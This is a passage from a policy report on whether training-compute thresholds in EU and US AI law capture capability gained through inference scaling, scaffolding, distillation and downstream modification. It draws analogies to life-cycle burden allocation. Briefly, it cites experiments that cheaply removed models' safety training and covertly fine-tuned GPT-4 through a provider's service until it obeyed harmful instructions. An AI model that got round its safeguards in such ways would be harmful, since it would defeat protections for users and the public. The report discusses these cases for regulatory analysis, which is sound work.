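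In *The Inference Gap*, a presentation at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model that has already escaped the European threshold in this way. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for o1. The example shows that a model well under the threshold could keep up with a leading product of its day by reasoning at length. Without a figure for o1's training compute, however, it doesn't show how much inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute.

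### Few tasks or many

Whether the trade saves any compute depends on how often someone uses the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on training instead of 10^25 and makes up the difference with 1.6 million tokens per task. This borrows the token count from the GPQA comparison but treats it as one long agent task. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, then

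training saved = 10^25 − 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

inference per task = 2 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^6 = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP

break-even point = (9 × 10^24) ÷ (3.2 × 10^17) ≈ 28 million tasks

A company that handles 10 million such tasks a day would pass this point within three days, after which the small training run would mean using more compute overall. Someone with a thousand tasks would use 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP on them, about 1/28,000 of the training compute saved.

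The calculation leaves out the larger model's inference compute. If that model has 3.2 times as many parameters and needs 111,300 tokens per task, it uses about 0.7 × 10^17 FLOP per task, and the break-even point moves to about 36 million tasks. Task length makes much more difference. At 8,000 tokens per question, the smaller model uses less total compute until it has answered more than 5 billion questions.

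Ord makes the same point with an extreme case. If a person had only one question, a model could write trillions of tokens to answer it, as many as it was trained on, before the answer added noticeably to the total compute.

Companies with many customers have the opposite incentive. Epoch AI shows that if *β* orders of magnitude of training compute can replace *α* orders of magnitude of inference compute, a developer reaches a given level of performance with the least total compute by spending a share α/(α + β) of it on training. If α and β are equal, that share is half. In that case, a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could train with ten times as much compute, cut inference to a tenth and deliver the same quality with 20 units instead of 101. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that avoiding a threshold by relying on inference would therefore be expensive for a mass-market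 developer. A criminal group with one target, or a laboratory that wants a few hard problems solved, does not have this incentive to limit inference.

The cost is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that heavy inference may not stay expensive, because the price of any given capability drops so quickly. Some of that drop comes from better models, and only people who switch to them benefit from that part. Supply is growing too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that capacity for running agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 over the past year, while computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6.

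### Inference used to make training data

AlphaGo Zero shows how a developer can use inference to build a better model. DeepMind began with an untrained network. Two copies played 25,000 games of Go against each other, and each ran the network thousands of times to search through possible moves. The search chose better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games, and began another round with the improved network.

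After 36 hours of training, the improved program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search it still reached 3,055, a professional's standard, because training had built much of the search's benefit into the weights, where using it took no extra compute.

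Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won. For language models, the nearest equivalents are mathematics and programming, where a developer can generate many proofs or programs, test them and train on the ones that pass. Ord suggests that developers could do something similar with essays by having a model draft, edit and grade them, but the data's quality would depend on the grader's judgement.

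Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already resembles a single round of this process, because it trains the model towards the attempts that passed the check. It is unclear whether many rounds would improve a language model as much as they improved AlphaGo Zero. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company achieve this and thought that "should give pause". Ord also mentioned xAI's Grok 4, which used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training without a clear leap in performance. Epoch AI considers the evidence on scaling reinforcement learning limited, and thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

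Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for repeated rounds are in place. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than the standard recipe recommends, which makes each token cheaper to generate. Relative to that recipe, model size has been shrinking by about 42 per cent a year. But companies would choose small models anyway to serve customers cheaply, so the trend doesn't show what they do during training.

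Generating training data with an existing model can take little compute. Suppose V4-Pro generated a trillion tokens of worked solutions and DeepSeek trained the next model on the best tenth. Generating all of them would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Even where the law counts this compute, an extra 1 per cent will seldom push a model over a threshold. Regulators could count the operations correctly and still learn very little about how much the data had improved the next model.

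### Which premises hold

The evidence supports Ord's premise that inference compute at deployment can replace training compute, with each extra order of magnitude of inference replacing roughly one of training. There is even stronger support for the premise that a user with few tasks can afford this, given hacking runs that cost $10. Whether the substitution continues over several orders of magnitude depends on the task, and it doesn't for medical conversations. In hacking, most models were still improving at the largest budgets AISI tried, so a regulator has no basis for assuming a ceiling there. But nobody has shown that extra inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^27 FLOP across the full range of tasks.

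Ord's premise about the law fits the American statutes better than the EU law, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The EU's code of practice also requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, but only once the law covers them.

Models trained with more compute still tend to score higher at equal inference budgets, so a training-compute threshold can still identify the most capable models. But a threshold meant to catch every model capable of a particular attack will miss more of them as users use more inference compute on each attempt.

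When inference is used during training, extra compute produces better answers wherever a checker can tell good answers from bad ones. AlphaGo Zero showed that training can build those answers into a model, and reinforcement learning does some of this for language models in mathematics and code. No one has publicly proven that a developer can repeat this process to improve general ability quickly over a long period. This is also the hardest of these three claims for outsiders to test, because the evidence would first appear inside a company.

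## How much scaffolding, tools and teams of agents add

Scaffolding, the software around a model, also affects what the model can do. It changes what the model is connected to and how its separate calls fit together, whereas inference scaling changes how much the model computes on a task. Scaffolding often increases computation too, since an agent that plans, acts and checks its work makes many calls, but more structure can also reduce it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the simplest scaffold produced about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average. A scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles produced about 3,100 and scored higher with every model.

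### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can't open files or remember earlier conversations. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, makes up for this by running a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program crashes.

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task, its standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
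2. The model plans its next step and writes a request, for example to run the program's tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the tests. If the request is garbled, it can ask the model to try again.
4. The scaffold stores the result, here an error message that names a line of code, in the record.
5. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which may now ask to see that line.

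The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or tokens. The model's weights don't change during the loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's only information about earlier steps is what the scaffold puts in the prompt. Whoever builds the scaffold therefore decides what information the model gets, which errors it has a chance to fix and when it stops.

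Memory can also last beyond one task. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the code for each skill it learns and builds harder skills out of simpler ones (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). Tools can give a model new abilities. The same paper describes a chemistry agent built on GPT-4 that could take a short request to synthesise ibuprofen, look up a method and write the code for a laboratory robot.

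A team of agents is often one model that the scaffold calls several times with different instructions. In Triframe, a scaffold built by the evaluation group METR, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action. Several "actors" then propose actions, several "raters" compare them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. In METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. A team can divide up a large job, and a reviewer may catch another agent's mistake before that agent builds on it.

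### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

*C* is the compute used to train a model, and *C′* is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model that has no browser but took five times as much compute to train, the browser's gain is 5.

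They calculated the gains from other researchers' results and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the enhancements they studied had gains above 5 on at least one test, and several had gains above 20.

| Enhancement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts and arithmetic | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
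| Toolformer | Translation | None | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | Long-form questions | About 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Short programming problems | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

The LATS agent considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, for up to 80 calls. With LATS, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better on the programming problems than GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for training GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If those are right, a model below today's European threshold beat one above it on this test without any additional training. But part of the gain comes from the extra calls, and GPT-4 was tested without agent software.

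The measure works poorly for many agents. A model without tools can't operate a laboratory robot however much compute went into its training, so *C′* doesn't exist for that task. Where *C′* does exist, it varies with the task, as Toolformer's results show. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their methods look best. Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains multiply when developers combine enhancements. A regulator therefore can't multiply a model's training compute by a standard factor for scaffolding.

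### What training can absorb

Some of the enhancements of 2023 have become part of ordinary training. Users then prompted models to reason step by step, and developers now train models to do it. A developer could also train a scaffold's behavior into a model by recording everything an agent does and training the model to imitate the record.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this on competition mathematics with a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their scaffold arranged the calls in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls each proposed a solution, 16 more each combined four of those into a new one, and so on up to a single final answer:

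64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls

The model solved 43.6 per cent of the problems with the scaffold and about 31 per cent without it. Copies of the model trained to write out the scaffold's whole transcript in one go levelled off at about 36 per cent, which is roughly two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. Adjusting more of the weights during training made little difference, but training a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

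Tiny models trained on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle showed the same pattern. A student model of the same size didn't catch up even with more examples and longer training, but a larger one could. On an arithmetic task with 20 steps, a model that wrote out only a few of the steps did far worse than the same model in a scaffold, but it matched the scaffolded model's performance once it wrote out 19 or 20.

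Gai and colleagues then proved that some scaffolds do things a model can't do in one pass. One example is deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. Without a scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole map at once. A scaffold can query the model only about whether a street leads directly from A to B, keep a list of the places reached so far and work outwards. This takes at most *N*² queries for a map with *N* places.

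The proof relies on two classes of problems from complexity theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if some of their gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a language model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. NL contains the problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory, and the street-map task is among the hardest of them. The theorem assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven. If so, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every map, even if it first writes a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

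We can infer little about frontier models from this theorem. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so for an input of a million symbols the theorem allows some fixed multiple of 20 tokens of reasoning. Current reasoning models write many thousands, and Gai and colleagues note that longer reasoning can extend what a model can represent. The theorem also concerns maps of unlimited size. It doesn't predict how large a map has to be before a particular model fails, or whether the tasks that worry regulators are hard in this way.

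Their tests on a stronger model suggest that good training reduces the need for small scaffolds. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write Olympiad proofs, gained nothing measurable from trees of up to seven calls, but a tree of 40 calls produced a clear gain.

### The same model under different scaffolds

Starace's experiment used three scaffolds. One was a plain ReAct loop, one had a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Starace registered the predictions in advance. Each combination of model and scaffold was tried three times on each of 139 questions, though some runs failed. The table leaves out runs with a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models.

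| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, easier questions (points) | Best minus worst scaffold, harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56 per cent with the plain loop and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. If the faulty runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points instead of 28. The plain loop had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools. Gemini scored 75 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, and 86 per cent with the scaffold that writes a plan first.

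Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold did nothing when a tool failed. The improved scaffold retried failed calls and condensed the record. The full scaffold also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
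|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores moved by 8.5 to 13 points when the scaffold changed, but by only 2.5 to 5 when the model changed. A different model came first in each column, although the half-point lead in the middle column could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, among comparable frontier models, the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. But they chose nearly equal models and deliberately different scaffolds, which accounts for much of that result.

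With a wider range of models, the model matters more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed public SWE-bench results and estimated that the best and worst models differed by 47.9 points and the best and worst scaffolds by 37.6. These are associations, because a skilled team may both pick a strong model and write good software for it. Chance also affects the scores, which typically differed by about 5 points when teams submitted the same model and scaffold more than once.

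Smaller comparisons also find large effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a simulated customer-service test, but with 15 tasks per combination, 27 points is a difference of only four tasks. More tools aren't always better. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80 to 100 per cent.

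A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 per cent of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. It must therefore have solved six tasks with each scaffold that it didn't solve with the other, and 38 of the 39 with at least one. Some of those differences are probably luck. Still, an attacker who can try both scaffolds and recognise success can complete more tasks than either score suggests.

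How much a ranking of models changes with the scaffold depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the consistency of rankings across scaffolds at 0.85 for one benchmark and 0.15 for another, where 1 means every scaffold ranks the models the same way. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's three models, that held for the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest, but not for the harder ones, where the strongest model had the largest gap. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. That reasoning is the ability most likely to replace an outside planner, so the experiment may exaggerate how much scaffolding the models need in normal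 use. The three-role team clearly beat the plain loop only with Anthropic's models, so the result may not apply to other companies' models.

The best evidence against large gains comes from METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, much as AISI did for hacking, but at a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. METR notes that people usually supervise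 these products, whereas its tests ran unsupervised.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the best scaffolds built by outsiders reliably do better on software engineering than the best models in a minimal scaffold. In late 2024 they raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, but the gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the test has become too easy or scaffold builders haven't yet caught up with the newest models.

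Zhang and colleagues don't expect better models to make scaffolds unnecessary. They observe that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them as its models improved. This shows that companies still find scaffolds worth building, but it doesn't show how much each part adds. New versions of a scaffold aren't reliably better than old ones. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that ran 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. The releases solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, with no significant upward trend.

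Much of this evidence is consistent with the biggest gains coming from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one. Zhang and colleagues found large gains over a deliberately bare scaffold, while METR found none when it started from a sound one. As models learn in training to do some of what scaffolds used to do for them, the remaining gains move to harder tasks, which are also where dangerous abilities would first appear.

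### What a release-day test can miss

A developer who tests a model at release can use only the scaffolds that already exist. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5, nobody could have tested it with LATS, which researchers outside the company built later. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what the weights can do. They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic used such a buffer in 2023, when it counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts.

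The right size for such a buffer is hard to know, since changing the scaffold made no measurable difference in METR's tests but moved one model's score by 28 points in Starace's. Running a model under several scaffolds would at least show how much its score depends on them, and Starace suggests that even one alternative can reveal a fragile result. For a test of dangerous abilities, the developer should also report how many tasks the model solved under at least one scaffold, since an attacker can try several.

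Training a frontier model is expensive, but writing a scaffold is cheap, so far more people can do it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists people who fine-tune models or build scaffolds as a separate group, alongside developers, deployers and users. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model's own capabilities don't change. A system boundary drawn around training leaves out these improvements in scaffolding. A developer that offers its model as an online service can at least monitor how customers use it and cut off a dangerous agent, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Once a developer has published the weights, however, it may never learn that such an agent exists.

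## Dividing burdens and duties among developers, modifiers and deployers

A dangerous agent may run on one company's model after a second company has fine-tuned it, inside software that a third company has written. Lawmakers have to decide which of them must test the result, report incidents and answer for harm. Analysts in life cycle assessment (LCA) face a similar choice in allocation, when one process serves several products. The standard ISO 14044 sets an order of preference for the methods:

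1. Avoid dividing the burden. The analyst can split the process into smaller ones that each serve a single product, or expand the system to take in what the by-product does.
2. If that isn't possible, divide the burden along a physical relationship. A lorry carrying two goods burns more fuel for the heavier one, so weight is a reasonable basis.
3. If no physical relationship will do, use another one, such as price.

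The shares must add up to the original burden. If several methods are reasonable, the analyst must also show how much the choice of method changes the result.

### Corn ethanol and its animal feed

American ethanol plants ferment the starch in corn and sell much of what remains as animal feed. Growing the corn, making the fertiliser and distilling the alcohol all take energy, and for years researchers disagreed about whether ethanol delivers more energy than its production uses. In *Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals*, Farrell, Plevin and colleagues (2006) evaluated six of the studies and found that those reporting a net loss "incorrectly ignored coproducts and used some obsolete data".

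The researchers themselves estimated a gain of about 20 per cent, according to Grist's *Ethanol decent on efficiency but not on greenhouse gases, study finds*. David Pimentel of Cornell University, who had questioned ethanol's efficiency in several studies, replied that they had left out farm machinery and overvalued the by-products. In *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production*, a letter to *Science*, Hagens et al. (2006) complained that the analysis misunderstood energy return on investment and settled none of the underlying issues.

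American figures show how much depends on the feed. The US agriculture department's Office of Energy Policy and New Uses, in *The Energy Balance of Corn Ethanol* (2002), estimated that a gallon of ethanol takes 77,228 British thermal units (Btu) to make and contains 83,960. It then divided the energy used in production between ethanol and its by-products in four ways.

energy return = energy in the ethanol ÷ energy charged to the ethanol

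| Basis for dividing the energy | Charged to ethanol (Btu per gallon) | Share of total | Energy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 77,228 | 100% | 1.09 |
| Energy needed to make a substitute for the by-products | 62,856 | 81% | 1.34 |
| Price | 56,049 | 73% | 1.50 |
| Energy content | 45,459 | 59% | 1.85 |
| Weight | 37,895 | 49% | 2.22 |

Every row describes the same field, plant and fuel. The office rejected weight because it is a poor guide to energy, calories because they measure nutrition rather than fuel, and prices because they change for reasons unrelated to energy. It preferred the substitution method, a form of system expansion. Without the by-products, farmers would need soybean meal and oil, so the office credited ethanol with the energy needed to produce that meal and oil.

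Even this method leaves a choice open. The credit is 14,372 Btu, and an analyst can subtract it from the energy used or add it to the energy produced:

subtracted: 83,960 ÷ (77,228 − 14,372) = 1.34

added: (83,960 + 14,372) ÷ 77,228 = 1.27

In *Environmental, economic, and energetic costs and benefits of biodiesel and ethanol biofuels*, Hill, Nelson and colleagues (2006) found a gain of 25 per cent even after counting farm machinery, factory buildings and the workers' households. Almost all of that gain came from the credit for animal feed.

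Allocation explains only part of the dispute, though. Hammerschlag (2006), in *Ethanol's Energy Return on Investment*, put six corn studies on a common basis and found returns between 0.84 and 1.65. The lowest came from Pimentel and a co-author, who charged 93 per cent of the energy to ethanol. They also estimated that a litre takes 30.1 megajoules to make, when the other five studies put it between 19.3 and 22.0. A litre of ethanol contains 23.6 megajoules, so

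with 93% charged to ethanol: 23.6 ÷ (30.1 × 0.93) = 0.84

with 75% charged to ethanol: 23.6 ÷ (30.1 × 0.75) = 1.05

Using the 75 per cent share from another of the six studies turns the loss into a small gain, but using the 82 per cent share from a third study would still leave a loss.

Work Truck's *Critics Blast Anti-Ethanol Study* quotes a group of ethanol's defenders who wanted to go further. They argued that ethanol's share should include only the energy used to turn corn into ethanol, not the energy used to grow the corn. Farmers who buy the feed could make the same argument, and then the energy used to grow the corn would not be counted for either product. ISO prevents this by requiring the shares to add up to the total.

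Some governments have fixed the method for allocating emissions by law where money depends on the result. Wang et al. (2015) report that experts have no consensus on the method, that the EU's renewable energy directive requires allocation by energy content, and that American federal and Californian fuel rules often use substitution but do not require it. For biodiesel made from corn oil, Wang et al. calculated 14, 45 or 59 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on the method. *Policy implications of allocation methods in the life cycle analysis* points out that such differences can strongly influence whether a fuel qualifies under the American rules. A legislator who does not specify the method therefore leaves part of the law's scope undecided.

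### Recycled material

Recycling raises the same problem for products made years apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that producing a kilogram of new aluminium releases 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide and recycling a kilogram releases 1. A manufacturer makes a one-kilogram window frame from new aluminium. Years later, someone melts it down to make a bicycle, which nobody recycles. Making the two products releases 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide in total.

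The recycled-content method assigns each product the burden of producing its own material, 10 kilograms for the frame and 1 for the bicycle. This rewards buyers of recycled metal but gives the frame's maker no reason to design it for recycling.

Other analysts credit the frame for the new aluminium that its recycling avoids. They add the burdens of its production and recycling, then subtract the saving, which gives 10 + 1 − 10 = 1. They must then assign the remaining 10 to the bicycle, as if it were made of new metal, because otherwise the same saving would be counted twice.

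The European Commission's method for product footprints uses a compromise, the Circular Footprint Formula. Leaving out its terms for lost quality, energy recovery and disposal, it is

burden = (1 − c)V + c[A·R + (1 − A)V] + (1 − A)·e·(R − V)

where *V* is the burden of new material, *R* the burden of recycling, *c* the share of recycled material in the product and *e* the share that people recycle afterwards. *A* is the sharing factor, which divides the burdens and savings of recycling between the product that supplies the old material and the product that uses it. The frame has *c* = 0 and *e* = 1, and the bicycle has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.

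| Sharing factor | Frame | Bicycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 (recycled content) | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A = 0.8 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 11 |
| A = 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| A = 0.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 11 |
| A = 0 (credit for avoided material) | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The Commission keeps the factor *A* between 0.2 and 0.8. It uses 0.2 for materials such as metals, where demand for scrap exceeds supply, so most of the saving goes to products that supply scrap. It uses 0.8 for textiles, where old material is plentiful and buyers are few, so most of the saving goes to the buyers. The factor reflects a judgement about whose behaviour needs encouraging, so it cannot be measured empirically.

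### What a distilled model inherits

A "student" model distilled from the outputs of a "teacher" contains the results of earlier work that somebody else may have paid for. Suppose training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP, generating private training data with it took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on that data took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What counts towards the student's total | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
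| The student's own training and the data for it | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| What an equally good model would take to train without a teacher (assumed) | 3 × 10^25 |
| The student's training, the data and all of the teacher's training | 1.045 × 10^26 |

The top row corresponds to the recycled-content method and puts the student below every threshold for systemic risk or frontier models. The middle row, which is like treating the bicycle's metal as new, puts the student above the European threshold but below the American ones. The bottom row puts it above every threshold.

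The European Commission's guidance follows the top row. Providers may leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of their total, though they count the compute used to generate private data (see the section on current laws). But if a developer starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, the total includes the compute that produced those weights. Merging two models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold, although averaging the weights takes almost no computation and may barely improve the model. If a student were instead trained on both models' outputs, its total would include none of the compute used to train them.

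The difference has a practical reason. Someone who trains a model on the outputs of another company's model through an online service usually can't find out how much compute that other model took. This reason doesn't apply when one company trained both teacher and student, because the company knows the teacher's compute, which the exclusion leaves out.

California's counting rule doesn't mention distillation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, so it could have covered the student in the example. The final amendment adopted California's counting rule instead.

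The comparison with recycling is also flawed because a teacher model can train any number of students without losing anything, while the aluminium in a bicycle is no longer in a window frame. If the teacher's 10^26 FLOP were divided equally among a thousand students, each would be assigned 10^23, which is small next to its own training compute. Yet no student becomes less capable because the teacher has trained others. Assigning the whole 10^26 to every student avoids this problem but covers tiny models that a person could train over a weekend, which is why New York's bill needed a minimum cost.

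The middle row is the most sensible for a rule meant to find capable models, because it depends on what the student can do, but it is also the hardest to calculate. Heim and Koessler made the same observation about effective compute. A regulator who has to test the student to estimate the figure might as well use the test results directly.

### The one-third rule

Regulators have to decide whether a company that changes someone else's model, usually by reusing its weights, should take over any of the developer's duties. The EU's AI Act doesn't say when a downstream modifier becomes a model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

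The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter on people who modify large models. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a third of the pre-training compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at the rough price used earlier for older chips. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the limit today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

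A modifier may not know the original total and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

original model has systemic risk: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

any other general-purpose model: 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

These fallback values are usually stricter than the ordinary test. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26. If the company knows the original figure, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25 and it has no duties as a provider. If it doesn't know, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 and the company counts as a provider. The modifier therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the total, but the developer has no similar reason to provide it.

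A modifier who crosses the threshold normally has limited duties. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission's guidelines presume that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report incidents. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. The Commission's answers to common questions are therefore incomplete when they describe a modifier's duties simply as documenting the changes.

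Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three unrelated companies modify it one after another. Each adds 30 per cent of the original compute, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Version | Compute added | Running total | Added compute as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.0 × 10^24 | – |
| After company A | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 30% |
| After company B | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
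| After company C | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | 30% |

None of the three companies crosses the one-third line, yet the total nearly doubles and passes the European threshold for systemic risk. The original developer counts only its own work and work done on its behalf, so it has nothing to notify. Company C isn't a provider under the indicative test, so it needn't calculate a cumulative total, which would have to include the reused weights. If each company instead added 30 per cent of the version it received, all three would still be below the one-third line, but the total would reach 1.3³, or 2.2 times the original.

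An LCA analyst who divided the final model by compute would assign 52.6 per cent to the original developer and 15.8 per cent to each modifier. The one-third rule assigns the modifiers' shares to nobody. The Commission isn't bound by its own indicator and could decide that company C had significantly changed the model, but A and B would have made most of the change.

One fix would be to add up all modifications since the last version that had a provider. Company B would then reach 60 per cent and become a provider, although it changed the model no more than company A did. Companies would also need to pass records down the chain. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe a precedent in European food law, which requires each business to know whom it bought from and whom it sold to. They suggest that regulators might require modifiers to keep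 similar records of the original model and the changes they make.

A better running total would still miss important changes that take far less than a third of the original compute. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training at low cost and kept most of its capabilities. In another, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's online service until it acted on harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

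The GPT-4 case also raises the question of who made the modification. The customer chose the data, while OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights. The European Commission would decide such cases individually and thinks control over the weights may be an important factor. On that view, a company could be responsible for changes others make to its model if it offers fine-tuning as a service, but not if it publishes the weights.

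### Agents built without any training

Someone who builds an agent around an existing model may add no training compute. Such a builder falls below the indicative test's one-third compute threshold and so cannot become a provider of the model under that test, however much the scaffold improves the model's performance. The broader standard of a significant change in capabilities could in principle cover a scaffold, but the guidelines discuss modifications only in terms of training.

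European law instead distinguishes the model from the system built on it. The agent's builder may be the provider of an AI system, and its duties then depend largely on what the system is for. The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems cover listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that searches other people's software for security holes isn't on that list, so its builder could have few duties under the Act even if the agent is dangerous. The model's provider has duties if the model counts as posing systemic risk. If it doesn't, as with the small model at the start of the report, nobody has to assess the model and the agent software together.

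In one case, an agent's builder can become the model's provider without training anything. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU market, and someone else builds the model into a system and sells it there, the Commission treats that person as the model's provider. A small firm could therefore take on a large laboratory's duties because of a licence term, without having the laboratory's training records or the staff to evaluate the model.

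Williams and colleagues define downstream developers more broadly, as anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. They sketch a test that doesn't depend on compute alone. A downstream developer would have duties only if the original model is already regulated and one of two things is true:

- The developer knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
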